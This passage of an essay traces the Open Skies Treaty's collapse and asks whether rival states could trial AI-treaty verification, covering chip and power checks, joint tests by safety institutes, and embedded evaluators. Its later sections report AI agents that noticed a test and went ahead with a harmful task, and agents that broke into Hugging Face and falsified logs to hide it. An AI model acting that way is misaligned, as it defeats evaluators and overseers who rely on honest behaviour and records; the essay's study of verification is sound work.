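Joe Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, so his election in November 2020 made a return seem possible. His administration spent its first months studying whether to rejoin, but on 27 May 2021 the deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, told the Russian government that the United States would not. The State Department blamed Russia's failure to return to compliance and its recent conduct towards Ukraine. Russia had massed troops near the Ukrainian border that spring.

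### Russia's exit

After the United States left, Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington and would keep letting Russian crews fly over American bases on their territory. The replies did not satisfy Russia. On 15 January 2021, five days before Biden took office, the Russian foreign ministry announced that it would begin the procedure for leaving the treaty. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later said that Russia would reconsider if the United States came back.

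The Duma approved the withdrawal on 19 May, a week before Sherman's message. The bill's stated reason was that the United States could still obtain information from the flights through its NATO allies. Russia notified the other members on 18 June and left on 18 December 2021.

Russia had reason to complain about the imbalance. Canada and the European members could take over the American share of the flights over Russia, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. The treaty already barred the allies from giving the images to Washington. Even if they had promised again not to do so, nobody could have checked whether one intelligence service was showing pictures to another. In 1990 the Soviet delegation had wanted every signatory to receive every image, but thirty years later Russia left the treaty because it feared the images would reach the United States.

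The complaint doesn't prove that Russia wanted to stay. Russia had modern aircraft and had used its full quota, which suggests that it valued the flights. But by the autumn of 2021 its military was preparing to invade Ukraine and would not have welcomed flights along the border like those of 2014. The Duma voted too early for these preparations to have been the whole reason for leaving, but they may have made losing the treaty easier to accept.

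### Which explanation fits best

Russian breaches alone cannot explain the American exit. Poland and Lithuania border Kaliningrad and had more reason than the United States to object to Russia's limit on flights there, yet they stayed in the treaty. The restricted areas were a very small part of Russia, and American crews still made 16 flights over Russia and Belarus in 2017 with both restrictions in place.

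The United States lost little by leaving the treaty in 2020 because its satellites were better than the treaty's aircraft. That had already been true when the Senate approved the treaty in the early 1990s, so it doesn't explain the decision to leave. The spread of commercial satellite images did weaken the argument that the allies needed the flights.

Cost was a minor reason for the American and Russian withdrawals. Congress was prepared to pay for new American planes in 2018, and Voice of America reported that the defence act for 2020 also included money for them. Russia had already paid for its own. Smaller members felt the expense more. The OSCE's 2012 overview noted that some states no longer used their active quotas, and warned that the treaty might become marginal as budgets shrank and governments worried more about terrorism than about conventional forces. None of these states left,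 though, since hosting overflights costs much less than conducting them.

American politics best explains when the United States withdrew. The Trump administration had already left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, and Republicans in Congress had been attacking Open Skies since at least 2016. Congressional Democrats accused Trump of forcing the withdrawal through during the pandemic. But party politics is an incomplete explanation, since a Republican president proposed the treaty in 1989, it took effect under another Republican, and a Democratic president later chose not to rejoin.

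Much of the treaty's later trouble stemmed from the collapse of relations between Russia and the United States after 2014. Russia had closed the strip beside Abkhazia in 2010, yet the members still celebrated their 1,000th flight in August 2013. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, such disputes irritated diplomats in Vienna. Afterwards, American politicians treated each refusal as proof of bad faith, and every concession had opponents at home. Still, bad relations did not make the American exit inevitable, since both countries were investing in new aircraft in 2018. If the administration in Washington had been less hostile to arms control treaties, the flights might well have continued until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, though it is hard to see how they could have continued after that.

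### What the trial flights had shown in advance

Some of these problems had already appeared in the trials, when hosts closed parts of their airspace to trial crews. Russia and Turkey also closed airspace after 2002, although it had been reasonable to expect that closures would end once flights were no longer voluntary. These closures breached the treaty, and the other members had to decide what to do about them.

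The trials had also shown that money could become a problem. The Ukrainian parliament worried about the cost of hosting and flying, and Germany stopped flying its own aircraft after a collision in 1997. The German parliament did not approve money for a replacement, an Airbus A319, until November 2015. In 2019 the United States was still flying the same type of aircraft as in the 1990s.

Film was another known weakness, since digital aerial cameras were on sale before the treaty took effect. But nearly all the trial crews had used similar film cameras, so none had a technical lead for others to resent. Participants could therefore expect film to become obsolete, but the trials had given them no reason to foresee a political fight over replacing it.

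The trials were a better guide to flights over missile sites than most people would have expected. Russia let trial crews fly over its missile silos, and under the treaty both Russia and the United States regularly used the flights to monitor missile and missile defence sites. The most damaging disputes were over a ten-kilometre strip in the Caucasus and a refused flight over Georgia, places of little military importance to most members.

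The trials could not have revealed the risk of the 2018 deadlock. If Georgia had declined a Russian trial flight in 1998, the two countries would have lost one mission and the others would have kept flying. In 2018, under the treaty, Georgia's refusal blocked a decision that all the members needed.

The trial overflights also could not have shown the later cycle of restrictions between Washington and Moscow. A trial partner that felt badly treated could stop issuing invitations without accusing anyone of a violation. The two countries also exchanged only four trial missions in ten years, so they had few occasions to disagree. The trials could not have shown the disputes over certification either, because signing a trial certificate gave nobody the right to fly. A delegation had no reason to withhold its signature until certification let Russian aircraft with new cameras fly over American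 bases.

### The treaty in late 2026

The treaty is still in force. The Arms Control Association lists 32 remaining members, and the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* says the commission still meets every month and reviews the quotas each year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists 33 members, which seems to be a mistake, since 34 states joined and two have left. Kyrgyzstan has not yet ratified the treaty. Belarus, which once shared its quota with Russia, remains a member, and the Dutch government's treaty database records no renunciation by it.

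Of the 32 members, 28 now belong to NATO. The others are Belarus, Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine. If the NATO members still keep to their agreement not to fly over one another, they can observe only those four countries, and Ukraine is at war.

Bosnia has become a regular destination. Its defence ministry announced at least three flights there in 2026:

| Dates | Aircraft | Observing states |
|---|---|---|
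| 18–22 May | German A319 | Germany, Croatia, France, the Czech Republic, Hungary |
| 15–19 June | Turkish air force plane | Turkey, Britain, Slovakia |
| 7–11 September | Romanian An-30 | Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Spain, Portugal |

Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026) covers the May flight, and two notices from the Bosnian broadcaster RTV SLON, *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026) and *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026), cover the later ones. Fourteen countries shared the three flights. Before each flight, Bosnian specialists were to inspect the sensors and agree on the route with the visitors in Sarajevo, much as hosts had done in the trials. The An-30 is the same type of aircraft that Romania flew over Hungary in 1991.

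These flights keep crews trained and the procedures in use. They may also reassure Bosnians, but they reveal nothing about the Russian forces that most members joined the treaty to watch.

In November 2026 the treaty came up again in talks about ending the war in Ukraine. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reported that European diplomats had told the Financial Times they were ready to discuss Cold War-era arrangements for preventing conflict with Russia, including Open Skies and limits on missile deployments. The week before, the Trump administration had alarmed European governments by raising the idea of new security "frameworks" agreed with Moscow, according to UNN's *Europe is ready to discuss with Russia the revival of Cold War-era* (2026). Those governments wanted to be part of any such negotiation and insisted on a settlement in Ukraine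 first.

The diplomats doubted that the talks under way in Abu Dhabi between Russia, Ukraine and the United States would produce a breakthrough. No one had announced a schedule for European arms control talks with Russia, according to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times*. Inforos' *Рябков* (2026) reports that on 20 November the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no agreement on another three-way round, but that Moscow was working on a visit by representatives of Britain, France and Germany.

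The reports discuss reviving the treaty, but it no longer includes Russia or the United States. Both would presumably have to apply as new members, and Ukraine or Georgia could then block Russia's application, as Turkey blocked Cyprus's.

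## Could rival states test verification before they sign an AI agreement?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement that lets either inspect the other's AI work. But researchers have proposed ways to check compliance with such an agreement, and governments and companies have begun exercises that resemble the Open Skies trials in some respects.

### What inspectors would have to check

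In a training run, a company uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to process large amounts of data and adjust an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An agreement could cap the size of training runs, require governments to give notice of them, or require tests of finished models before release. Inspectors would then need to know how much computing a run used, where the chips are and what they are doing, and what a finished model can do.

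Chips and data centres are easier to inspect than models, because they are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm before it happens. Its example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, so inspectors had to tell them apart by their warheads. The argument is sound for a model's behaviour, but it applies much less to a data centre's electricity use.

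Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed possible checks for three example policies. Many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, they concluded, but wider access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme with six layers of checks. One layer relies on the chips themselves, and the others on equipment outside the chips or on people. Its methods include:

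| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from the chip | The chip produces a secure record of the work it has done | A rival has to trust whoever designed the chip |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record the data that chips exchange, which is heavy when they train one model together | The traffic may reveal the model |
| Partial re-execution | Inspectors repeat a randomly chosen stretch of a training run and compare the results | They need the code, the data and a snapshot of the model |
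| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, from which inspectors estimate the amount of computing | Power use does not reveal the purpose of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Employees need protection from their own government |

Several layers of verification make cheating harder if they fail independently. Three such checks that each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time would all miss it in only 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a government that controls the building, the power supply and the staff might defeat all three in the same way, and then the figure would be closer to 30 per cent.

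Governments could also verify an agreement without a shared system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty in which the United States and China each run their own verification, so neither has to trust the other's instruments. NATO hoped for a similar advantage in 1989 from flying its own aircraft. The draft also borrows a promise from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that neither side will interfere with the other's satellites and other remote sensing.

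The literature on AI agreements takes most of its precedents from nuclear treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest. But Open Skies may be a better guide to limiting what inspectors can record. Its inspectors took home detailed pictures of the host's territory, so the negotiators had to decide how much detail the sensors could capture. The same question would arise for inspectors with access to a model or a data centre.

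### Joint tests by government institutes

The nearest thing to a calibration trial for AI took place in October and November 2024. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They wanted to compare their methods and were not trying to learn anything new about the model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on a set of school mathematics problems and a reading test with some unanswerable questions:

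| Institute | Mathematics, per cent correct | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

(The F1 score combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found.)

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and records and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different rules for picking the final result out of the text. Singapore corrected its score to 96.2.

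The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, more than their two margins of error combined. Those margins measure variation within one institute's results and leave out differences between institutes. The German and French calibration targets had the same fault, which the Open Skies signatories found only when they used both in one exercise.

The reading scores differ by more than nine points, although nobody made a mistake. The Americans wrote more detailed instructions for the model and spent more time improving them. Such a gap would be a serious problem in a treaty that restricted models above a certain level of ability. A government could give its own model basic instructions and report a low score without breaking any rule, much as a crew could gain height by choosing a convenient target.

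The institutes belong to an International Network that governments set up in 2024. Its second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which institutes and offices from eight governments and the European Commission tested AI agents together. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send a message or run a program. Participants gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the safe response was to refuse. Others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model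 behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of cases on average and the smaller in about 23 per cent.

These figures are hard to interpret, partly because an agent could also fail by being too clumsy to finish even a harmless task. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Human assessors disagreed about cases such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Two other models also judged the results, and they disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

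In at least seven English cases, an agent appeared to realise that it was in a simulation. One of them went ahead with a harmful task while warning against doing such things in reality. A model might therefore behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards, without anyone in the host government intending it. Open Skies inspectors never had this problem, because a camera takes the same picture whether or not anyone is testing it.

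In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models hacking problems and changed one setting at a time. The choice of problem set affected the results most. On one set of 79 problems, each model tried every problem ten times. One model solved 45 of them in some attempts but not others, and the other did so with 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The tests for fraud and leaked data used a single run for each model and language, so their results are less certain.

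The Network met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished its first guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. It now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American institute said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

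China is not a member, so the exercises test methods among friendly governments, as Western European crews did when they flew over one another's countries in 1994. The exercises can find mistakes in the code, but no participant has a strong reason to hide anything or to suspect the others of doing so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers did not expect, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at a meeting with President Trump. Their promises included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

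By then, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to use several independent organisations, let them publish their findings and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits. They also asked that payment not depend on the results, and that evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including to systems, data and staff.

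Much like the host of a trial flight, the company chooses its visitors, and no law obliges it to invite them again. NPR describes the relationship between company and evaluator as unequal, with possible conflicts of interest, and reports doubts about the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Even an independent evaluator with full access could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

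No government would give a rival's inspectors the access of a senior employee, but one of the letter's conditions could suit rivals. It lets a company remove material before publication only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as customers' data, intellectual property and public safety. Evaluators working under that condition would soon learn whether a company can protect its secrets without hiding its failures. Inspectors from a rival state would need a similar rule.

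### The American and Chinese dialogue

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks about AI. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Apart from the name, the two governments' statements are almost identical, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Both mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither passage provides for inspection.

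On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went a little further, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to verification, and it could lead to something like the Network's 2024 exercise if the two sides compared results as well as methods.

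In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and probably employ technical staff. The notifications could show each side whether the other reports promptly and accurately. This would be a modest test of verification, similar to the standard messages that Open Skies states exchanged before each flight.

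Such a record could also serve a later agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a period without incidents as one condition under which states might relax limits on AI. The paper rates this condition as highly verifiable, which seems optimistic. In one incident that VOA describes, AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform and tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs. A government might also have its own reasons not to report an incident.

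Relations between the United States and China remain poor on AI. The United States tightened its curbs on AI chips for China days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) doubted the goodwill would last. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same day, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*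 (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He still thought that dialogue could help build confidence.

### How the cases compare

| | Open Skies trials | Network's joint tests | Embedded evaluators | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Former opponents and some neutral states | Friendly governments | Companies and the evaluators they admit | Two rivals |
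| What they inspect | Territory, aircraft and cameras | Models, using mostly public tests | Models, incidents and company practices | Nothing yet; they plan to exchange views, testing methods and incident reports |
| Secrets at risk | Positions of forces, and some detail of equipment | Few | Weights, training methods, customers' data | Weaknesses that incidents and tests reveal |
| Who builds the instrument | Manufacturers that sell to any member | The institutes, which can read each other's code | Evaluators, often using the company's systems | Nobody yet |
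| Pace of change | Film cameras served for the whole decade | New models can outdate a test within a year or two | The same | The same |

None of the three AI cases involves one government measuring another's chips or training runs, though these would be the easiest things to measure physically. The institutes have the most experience of measuring and the least reason to distrust one another, while the reverse is true of the Americans and the Chinese. In 1990, Canada and Hungary belonged to opposing alliances but were willing to try out procedures. An AI trial might likewise start between a close American partner and China, or with a third country as host.

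### The argument for trials and its weak points

The case for holding trials before rivals sign an agreement rests on five premises:

1. An agreement on AI will work only if each side can check the other.
2. Methods of checking contain faults that people find only by using them together.
3. Rivals can use the methods together without exposing secrets worth stealing.
4. Governments will take part before a treaty obliges them to.
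5. What they learn will still apply when the agreement takes effect.

If all five hold, rivals have good reason to begin early.

States that need checks do not necessarily have to test them before signing. Most Open Skies trials took place after the treaty was signed in 1992, when crews could test their cameras against its 30-centimetre resolution limit. A trial before an AI agreement would have no such limit, but it could serve the same purpose as the Canadian and Hungarian flight of January 1992, which was to show negotiators what each sensor could do. If inspectors can estimate the size of a training run only to within 20 per cent, negotiators should know that before they choose a limit.

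The claim that joint use exposes faults is the best supported. When several teams measured the same thing, they found calibration targets that disagreed by 20 per cent in one case and mathematics scores that differed by 6.5 points in another. Friendly governments can find many such faults without a rival, as the institutes did in 2024. But a rival's engineers would look harder for rules that favoured the other side, and their agreement would count for more.

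Secrecy is the most serious objection to such trials. Open Skies sensors were ordinary technology that any member could buy, and a photograph of a tank does not let anyone build one, but a stolen AI model is ready to use. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one portable drive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also involve sensitive information that could leak to the partner. The test questions may show what a government knows about such weapons.

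Rivals could avoid this by practising on open models and public data. Like the first trial flight, which carried no cameras, such an exercise would prove little about the hard question of whether inspectors could enter a secret data centre without learning too much. Negotiators would have to develop a method for those inspections separately, with instruments that record as little as possible.

The political objection is that relations were improving in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed, the old alliances were dissolving and Russia wanted good relations with the West. In 2026, by contrast, the United States is restricting China's access to chips to keep its lead. The Open Skies record partly supports this objection, because the United States and Russia seldom flew over each other even in the 1990s. But the first flight took place while the Warsaw Pact still existed, and Russian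 observers flew over American bases in Germany during the Kosovo war. Governments that were openly at odds could still keep up a small technical exercise that required little of them.

Ten years of trials, as Open Skies had, would be far too long for AI. The school mathematics test was too easy to distinguish the best models when the institutes used it in 2024, and within about a year they had shifted their attention from models that answer questions to agents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that START had a term of 15 years and outlasted the Soviet Union. Few people would trust a technical rule about AI for half that time. Physical measurements should stay useful for longer than tests of behaviour, since every data centre needs electricity. But each new type of chip does more computing with the same power, so inspectors would have to recalibrate for it, as Open Skies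 crews did for each new film.

Trials could also do harm. A host learns from them what inspectors miss, and it learns this more precisely from a better trial. But the inspectors learn it too, and can allow for it when they set the limit. A government might also use voluntary trials to appear cooperative while avoiding an agreement, as Russia may have done before 2001. A fixed end date and a published list of refusals would make that harder.

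### One modest trial, as an illustration

This trial is invented and uses round numbers to make the arithmetic clear. Two rival states want to know how well inspectors can detect undeclared computing from electricity use. They agree to run a trial for about two weeks in one country and repeat it later in the other.

**What the host declares.** The host sets aside a hall with 1,000 chips of a type on open sale and a single power cable. It declares the number of chips, the layout and the work it will run, which is the training of an open model on public data. Each run lasts ten hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, that comes to

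1,000 × 36,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.44 × 10²² operations.

This is tiny by the standards of 2026, and none of it is secret.

The visitors take measurements with a meter on the cable. To deal with fears of hidden equipment, they buy two identical meters in a third country. The host picks one for the cable and may take the other apart. The meters have no radio, and both sides read the one on the cable together.

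**How they estimate error.** First the host makes five honest runs while the visitors watch the software. Cooling and the weather affect the readings, which come to 9.5, 10.5, 10.0, 9.5 and 10.5 megawatt-hours. The average is 10.0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.5. The visitors decide to report any later run that uses more than 11.0 megawatt-hours, two standard deviations above the average. If errors follow the usual bell curve, they can expect these results:

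| Undeclared extra work | Expected reading | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 MWh | 2 per cent (a false alarm) |
| 5 per cent | 10.5 MWh | 16 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 11.0 MWh | 50 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 12.0 MWh | 98 per cent |

To check the prediction, the host then makes 20 more runs. A referee from a third country picks ten of them by lot, and in those the host secretly adds 20 per cent more work. After each run, the visitors must write down whether they think the host cheated. The Open Skies trials seem to have included no such test.

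Even if the visitors catch all ten violations, their true chance of missing any given violation could still be as high as 26 per cent, because inspectors with that miss rate would catch ten in a row in about one trial in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The host could also waste electricity during the five honest runs, so that the power used by extra work would later look normal. The visitors should therefore choose the software settings for those runs themselves.

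If the trial's blind spot of about 10 per cent also held for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a state could hide 10²⁵ operations, about 700 times the size of a run in the trial. The negotiators would have to set a lower limit to allow for this, or add another check.

The host may keep the visitors out of every building except the test hall and refuse photographs, network taps and copies of anything except the meter readings. It may reject individual visitors. The visitors may refuse to sign the results if the host changes the hall or the software after the first five runs. Either side may end the trial at any time. Both must record each refusal in the joint report, with the date and a reason, which Open Skies trial partners did not have to do.

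The meter could not find a data centre that the host had left off its declaration. To find one, each government would still depend on its satellites, its other intelligence and people willing to report it.
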